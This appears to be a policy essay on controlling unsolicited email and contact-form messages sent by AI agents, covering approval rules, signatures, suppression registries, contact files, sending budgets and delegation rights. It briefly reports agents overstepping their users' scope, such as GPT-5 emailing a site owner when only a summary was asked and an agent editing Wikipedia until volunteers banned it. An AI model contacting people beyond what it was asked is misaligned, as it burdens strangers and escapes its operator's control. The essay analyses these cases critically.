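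Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists spamming crisis helplines and coordinating harassment across several platforms among its examples of banned conduct. These examples don't settle whether an agent may send one polite email to a stranger, or whether thousands of agents may each send one.

### Approval before every first contact

Simon Willison thinks a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. A simple software rule could enforce this by requiring a person's approval before the program sends a message to anyone its operator has never written to.

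Much of the software already exists. Schoon reports in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that Claude, which could once only draft Gmail messages, can now send them. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that by default Claude asks before sending each one, except in Auto mode. A journalist who tried ChatGPT's equivalent feature for TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* had to click "Allow" before the email went out. Google's Gemini told him that it couldn't send messages directly.

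The companies' agents can also send messages through a web browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that always need explicit permission, such as entering sensitive information, but sending a message is not on the list. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome Safely* says that the side panel in Cowork, an Anthropic agent product, starts in automatic mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says that the product asks for confirmation before "high-impact actions" and requires supervision on certain sites.

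| Product and setting | What happens before a message goes out |
|---|---|
| Claude with Gmail, default | The user approves it |
| Claude with Gmail, Auto mode | An automated check looks for risky actions but can miss them |
| Claude in Chrome, "Skip all approvals" | Claude doesn't ask, and no automatic check runs |
| ChatGPT with a connected app | ChatGPT may ask, unless the user has chosen "Allow all actions" |
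| Gemini Agent in a web browser | Gemini may ask, depending on the task |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* and Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Google also advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may not be able to stop a mistake.

These settings depend on the type of action and its risk. They are the same for a first email to a stranger and a reply to a colleague, although software could distinguish the two by checking the recipient against the user's contacts and sent mail.

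People may stop reading what they approve. OpenAI warns that users who see too many confirmations learn to confirm everything. Kadaboina built a system that asked customers of a technology company to accept new terms of service, and the median customer spent less than four seconds on the screen.

Restricting approval to first contacts would help, because most people write to few strangers. Approval would also make mass campaigns expensive if the approver read the messages. Checking the 10,000 messages in the earlier example at a minute each would take about 167 hours. At $25 an hour, that would add $4,167 to the campaign's cost and raise the number of sales needed to cover the total from two to 30. At four seconds each, checking would cost about $278, and four sales would be enough. The effect on mass campaigns depends on whether software can make people slow down, for example by limiting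 approvals to 20 an hour.

Some operators don't want to read their agents' mail. A woman interviewed for *A Life of Its Own* connected an email tool to her AI companion so that it could write to pen pals without her seeing the letters. She considered the correspondence part of the companion's own life. If a rule required approval only for first contacts, she would have to approve the first letter to each pen pal but could leave the later ones unread. Each pen pal could decide after the first letter whether to continue.

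Approval works best against accidents. It does little when the person approving wants to deceive, as in the Reddit experiment.

### Giving an agent an identity

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number. Someone dealing with the AI could use the identifier to look up information such as the system's safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. The researchers thought identifiers were most warranted where an AI could have a large effect, and gave contacting real people as an example.

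The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards and open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. NIST's early identity work focused on agents that use an organisation's own systems, so it may do little at first for strangers who receive messages from agents.

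The Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote the netiquette guides of the 1990s, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is developing signatures for requests to websites. Suppose a translation firm's agent wants to use the contact form on a museum's website. Under the group's main design, this would work roughly as follows:

1. The firm creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a standard address on its own website.
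2. The agent prepares its request to the museum. It adds the time, an expiry time and the location of the firm's public key.
3. The agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the museum's web address and these details, then attaches the signature to the request.
4. The museum's server fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.
5. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the server knows which firm's key signed the request. It then applies the museum's own policy on agents.

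A toy example shows why the private key can stay secret. Suppose the details to be signed reduce to 4, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The agent calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the signature is 16. The museum calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4 and matches the original number. If somebody had altered the details so that they reduced to 5, the check would fail. Real systems use enormous numbers, and often different mathematics, so it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

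A valid signature proves that someone with the firm's private key signed the request, but not that the museum wanted to hear from the firm or that the message is true. A nuisance sender can identify itself correctly, as with signed phone calls. In the basic design, the signature covers the text typed into the form only if the signer chooses to include it.

Web Bot Auth covers contact forms but not email, which already has DKIM signatures for domains. Email still lacks a standard way to say which AI agent wrote a message and who runs it. RFC 3834's Auto-Submitted header could help, because its format allows extra fields, and a 2009 standard for automatic notifications uses one to give the owner's email address. An agent's message could carry something like this:

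`Auto-Submitted: auto-generated; agent-id="anna-17"; owner-email="office@lingua.example"`

The agent-id header is invented for this example. If the firm included it in its DKIM signature, nobody could change it without breaking the signature. Mail programs could then sort agents' messages automatically, though European law would still require a disclosure that people can read.

If most people deleted labelled mail unread, honest agents would lose readers and concealment would be rewarded. The agent Tenner complained that websites reward concealment too. Email providers could give labelled messages some advantage, such as a separate folder that recipients check when they like. They could also filter unlabelled mail from unfamiliar domains more strictly, but only slightly, because the filter would also catch some people who wrote their own emails.

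### Anonymous operators and open-weight models

Some operators, such as an employee whose agent reports misconduct, have good reasons to hide their names. Pattison and colleagues suggest that when a user could access something anonymously, the user's agent should by default identify itself only "as authorized". The agent would prove that somebody authorized it but would not name them.

One way to do this is with a credential from a trusted organisation that has checked the operator's identity. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a related idea, personhood credentials, which let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. Each website would see a different pseudonym for the same person. A mailbox provider could use such a pseudonym to limit or block an operator who keeps sending unwanted messages, without learning the operator's name.

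The organisation that issues the credentials may still know who holds them, and a court could order it to hand over its records. The Virginia court in *Jaynes* was worried about this kind of threat to anonymous speech. Proponents can reply that people who write their own anonymous email need no credential. But this protects those people only if providers keep accepting mail without credentials, and providers can't reliably tell which of that mail a person wrote.

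Identification rules are harder to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An operator can remove instructions to disclose that the sender is an AI, and the developer can't cut off access as it could with a model on its own servers. The developer may therefore be unable to enforce its usage policy against such operators.

Even an agent running on a laptop needs a way to deliver its email. Email providers can apply the same requirements to every sender without knowing which model it uses, so tying identification to domains and accounts would cover more agents than tying it to models.

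### Making a refusal cover more than one agent

After the complaints in September, iLands let people refuse email from the whole platform. Other platforms could do the same and enforce refusals in the email tool, so that no agent could write to a blocked address.

*A Life of Its Own* shows why the restriction belongs in code. One system it examined sends its user a message unless the model writes a specific marker to stay silent. If the model omits the marker, whatever it wrote goes to the user's phone. In another system, the program itself holds notifications during quiet hours. A program that checks a suppression list before every email similarly doesn't rely on the model to apply the restriction.

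A platform's list doesn't help with agents elsewhere. The obvious next step is a list shared by many platforms, similar to the National Do Not Call Registry. The FTC advised against such a registry for email in 2004, partly because spammers could use it to find working addresses. Modern cryptography solves part of this problem:

1. The registry turns each refused address, *a*, into a large number, H(*a*). It raises this number to a secret power, *k*, and publishes the result, H(*a*)ᵏ.
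2. An operator who wants to check an address calculates H(*a*) too, then disguises it by raising it to a random power, *r*. The operator sends H(*a*)ʳ to the registry.
3. The registry raises this to its secret power and returns H(*a*)ʳᵏ, without learning which address the operator is checking.
4. The operator reverses the effect of *r*, which leaves H(*a*)ᵏ, and looks for that value in the published list.

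The arithmetic takes place in a system where nobody can practically work out *k* from the published values. A spammer who downloads the list can't read the addresses or test guesses without the registry's help. Chrome uses a similar method to warn people about stolen passwords without revealing the passwords to Google.

This doesn't fully answer the computer scientist Edward Felten's objection to the 2004 registry. An operator who checks an address still learns whether it is on the list, and a match probably means that somebody uses it. The registry could limit each operator to 100 checks a day, so that testing a million addresses would take about 27 years. But a spammer with 1,000 false accounts could finish in 10 days, so the limit works only if the registry can verify who its users are.

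A mailbox provider such as Gmail already has a record of which of its users' addresses work, so it could let users refuse labelled agent mail and move that mail to a separate folder without telling the sender. Each provider would check only its own users' preferences, so there would be no central service that could fail. The arrangement would depend on agents labelling their mail.

### A published request not to write

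People could also refuse in advance, as site owners do to web crawlers with robots.txt. Canada's spam law already gives legal effect to such a refusal when it appears beside a published address. People could put a machine-readable version in a small file on their website, either refusing all messages from AI agents or permitting only certain subjects. Many organisations already publish a similar file, security.txt, with contact details for reporting security flaws.

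There is a little evidence that agents would comply with the request if they found it. Valdris, the iLands agent selling a game adventure, obeyed one publication's AI policy but missed another's. Kadaboina cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents. Only 6 had an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, and 16 had no clear statement either way.

Kadaboina's own proposal deals with agents that use other agents' services, but operators could adapt it. Before each action, an agent would record which clause of the other side's policy it had checked, what it decided and why. A record of an email to Jay, the database developer, might read, "I checked the contact file on his website. It permits questions about his product, so I will send the email." A platform could refuse to send any email without such a record. As Kadaboina concedes, the agent writes this record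 about itself, so somebody would still need to check whether the file gave that permission.

An agent can also find a person's address without seeing their instructions about contact. AI Village's agent found Rob Pike's address in the record of a code change, where a notice on his website would not have appeared. The rules could require an agent to look for the person's website before writing, which would usually take seconds. People without a website would still have to rely on the suppression list or their mailbox provider.

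### Limits on writing to strangers

Jay's one-message rule would restrict each agent separately, and iLands was considering limits for its own platform. Mailbox providers could set limits across every platform, because they can see how much mail each domain sends to their users.

Gmail already limits how many messages its account holders can send, normally 500 a day for a personal account and 2,000 for a business one. Those limits apply equally to mail to friends and strangers. A first-contact budget would count only messages to people who had never corresponded with the sender.

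Suppose a new domain could write to two strangers a day at each provider. If every recipient of the 10,000-message campaign used Gmail, the operator would need 167 domains to send its 333 messages a day. At $10 each, the domains would cost $1,670, far more than the campaign's $100 profit. If the recipients were split evenly among three providers, the operator would need 56 domains, for $560. A small daily budget for new domains can therefore work like a price on sending, without a payment system.

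Honest newcomers would face delays too. A new charity asking 50 venues about a fundraiser would need 25 days to write to them all if the venues used the same provider. Providers could reduce this delay by giving larger budgets to operators with verified identities and by raising budgets as recipients reply.

The other kind of budget would apply to recipients. It would work like the weekly cap in the iLands illustration, but would count agent emails from every platform. For example, each person could accept at most three a week.

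A limit of three messages a week would require a way to choose which ones arrive. If the first three got through, agents would rush to write early in the week. A random draw would reward operators for running more agents. A provider could instead choose the messages its software predicted the person would like, or let senders compete by offering refundable deposits, as in the attention bonds proposed in 2004. Each method has a drawback, but holding the remaining messages in a folder would let recipients look through them if they wished.

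Giving providers this power raises a competition problem. Google runs Gmail and makes Gemini, so it could set budgets that favoured its own agents. Pattison and colleagues have a similar worry about online platforms that block outside agents while promoting their own. Publishing the budgets and applying them equally would make favouritism easier to spot.

### Does the right to use an agent extend to inboxes?

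Some of these proposals would make it harder for people to have an agent write for them. Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use an online service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent, and that websites should need a good reason to block the agent.

They argue that, as in ordinary delegation, someone who acts for another person exercises that person's rights and needs no new ones. For example, a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient acts with the patient's authority. A website may have good reason to stop a subscriber from lending a password to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid. An AI agent isn't a potential customer, so they think using one is more like choosing a web browser.

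In return, agents would identify themselves and whom they act for, and websites would have to disclose how they treat agents. A website could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete risk. The restriction would have to suit that purpose, be no stricter than necessary, and do more good than harm. Pattison and colleagues say their work is close to the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026.

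Private inboxes differ because a stranger isn't entitled to use them. In the United States, you may generally email a stranger without permission, and your agent could have the same freedom if you delegate the task to it. But the recipient doesn't have to accept the message from either of you, just as the householders in *Rowan* didn't have to accept a sender's mail.

Pattison and colleagues require websites to justify restrictions because those websites have power over other people's lawful conduct. Someone who blocks AI email has no comparable power, so they shouldn't bear the same burden. Gmail does have such power because it carries mail for an enormous number of people. On this reasoning, Gmail would need strong evidence of harm to ban all AI email, but very little to let each user refuse it.

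The argument covers agents that act within a scope and for purposes set by their users, so it doesn't apply to many of the messages that agents initiate. When GPT-5 asked a website's owner for a missing file, its user had requested only a summary. Alexander Yue's agent had instructions to decide for itself what to do, so its questions to a philosopher hardly served a purpose Yue had chosen.

It is less clear how the delegation argument applies to volume. The argument subjects agents to the limits that would also apply to their users. At five minutes an email, one person would need 833 hours to write 10,000. If a person's limited time counts as a limit, the argument doesn't support a campaign of that size. But Pattison and colleagues might not accept that reading, because saving time is one of the main reasons they want people to have agents.

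Pattison and colleagues do accept limits on agents where large numbers of them would cause harm. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began creating and editing Wikipedia articles. It admitted to being an AI when volunteers asked, and they banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, since hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the people who review articles. Someone who gets 100 emails a week from agents has much the same problem.

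Their argument does count against a complete ban on agent email. Wealthy people have long had assistants who write to strangers, and an AI agent could give the same help to someone who struggles with the language or has a disability. A tenant might have an agent ask 20 landlords about accessible flats. The tenant could still name the landlords and approve the messages, so the approval rule would preserve most of the benefit.

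### One email under all the proposals

Razzlo, an agent on iLands, offered Jay a $20 research brief after he commented on Hacker News. If every proposal had been in force, the email would have gone through these steps:

1. Razzlo's owner gives it a scope: find research work, and contact at most five new people a week.
2. Razzlo finds Jay's comment, his website and his address. It looks for a contact file on the website. If Jay has used one to refuse AI agents, the process ends here.
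3. iLands checks whether Jay has refused its agents before. It also checks his address against the shared suppression list, using the disguised method.
4. Razzlo's owner reads the draft and approves it. A minute's reading costs about 42 cents at $25 an hour, which is affordable if roughly one email in 50 leads to a sale.
5. iLands adds a visible statement that the sender is an AI, a machine-readable mark and a way to contact the owner or whoever is responsible. Its mail server signs the message.
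6. Jay's mailbox provider checks the signature, the platform's budget, Jay's preferences and the number of agent emails he has received that week. It then delivers the message or holds it in a folder.
7. If Jay says no, iLands records his refusal in a database that every agent's email tool must consult.

Jay would receive at most one labelled message from iLands and would know whom to complain to. He had also received a message from Organ, whose agents don't run on iLands, so refusing iLands wouldn't stop Organ's messages. He would need to use the shared list or his mailbox provider to stop those.

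An operator who wanted to avoid the rules could skip the first five steps and ignore the last by running an open-weight model on a laptop, buying a $10 domain and signing the email "Anna". Jay's provider could still check the domain and apply its first-contact budget, but without a label it would not know that an agent had written the message. If Jay had limited himself to one agent email a week, Razzlo's honest message would count towards the limit, but Anna's would not.
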